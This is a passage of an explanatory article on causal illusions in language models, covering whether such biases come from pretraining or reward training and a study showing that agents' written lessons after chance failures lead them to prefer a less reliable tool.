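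Preferring the larger group isn't clearly a mistake, since 26 statements give more certainty than 13. The preference is harder to defend in a further test, where Mai and colleagues made the larger group slightly worse, with 16 good statements out of 24 compared with 9 out of 13. All four models still chose the larger group more often. When the groups were the same size, the same models favoured the better one, so they could use proportions in that case. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the bias but left it stronger than in people.

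### Reward training or human text?

The models in these studies had learned from large amounts of human writing before any reward training. People who feel better after a treatment often write that it worked, but they rarely write about the times they recovered without it. A model could learn the same faulty inference from such text without receiving a lucky reward.

The best evidence on whether a language model's biases come from pretraining or finetuning is in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). The researchers took two models pretrained on different text and finetuned two versions of each, one on its own instruction examples and one on the other model's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. Versions that shared pretraining had more similar biases than versions that shared instruction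 examples. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama and Mistral that other developers had trained.

However, instruction training teaches a model to imitate examples, so this experiment didn't test the effect of reward. Mai and colleagues' results allow only a weak comparison. They tested an ordinary Llama model and a version that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reward. The reasoning version showed less bias in the community task and was less likely to connect ambiguous events, but showed more bias in the investment task. The two models also differ in other training, so these differences can't be attributed to reward.

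Human text therefore seems a more likely source of causal illusions than reward, though no study here tests this directly. Reward could still strengthen them, for example if human graders prefer confident explanations to "there is no evidence of an effect". Testing one model on lists of patients with zero and positive contingencies, before and after reward training, would measure how much reward contributes.

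### False lessons without training

A language model can also act on a false lesson without any change to its weights. Many agents write notes about their past attempts and read them before the next one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such notes lead models to base decisions on chance results, using 11 current models and 256 invented tasks. Each task offered two tools, and a log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one was clearly more reliable.

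In one condition, the better tool had just failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson about the failure. A fresh session of the same model that read this lesson along with the full log chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read the log with an irrelevant note instead. The log showed the failure in both cases, so the lesson must have made the difference.

A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect. The lessons therefore led models to abandon a good action after bad luck. Skinner's explanation would instead suggest that they adopt a poor one after good luck. Avoiding the better tool was sometimes reasonable, since a recent failure might mean it had broken. The estimated effect was 18.1 percentage points when the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent, and 4.2 when it did.

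Bad luck clearly affected the next decision in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but the effect was below ten points in the three Claude and two GPT models.

The instructions for writing lessons probably contributed. After a failure, they called for concrete recovery procedures, even though there was nothing to fix. Adding a reminder to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.
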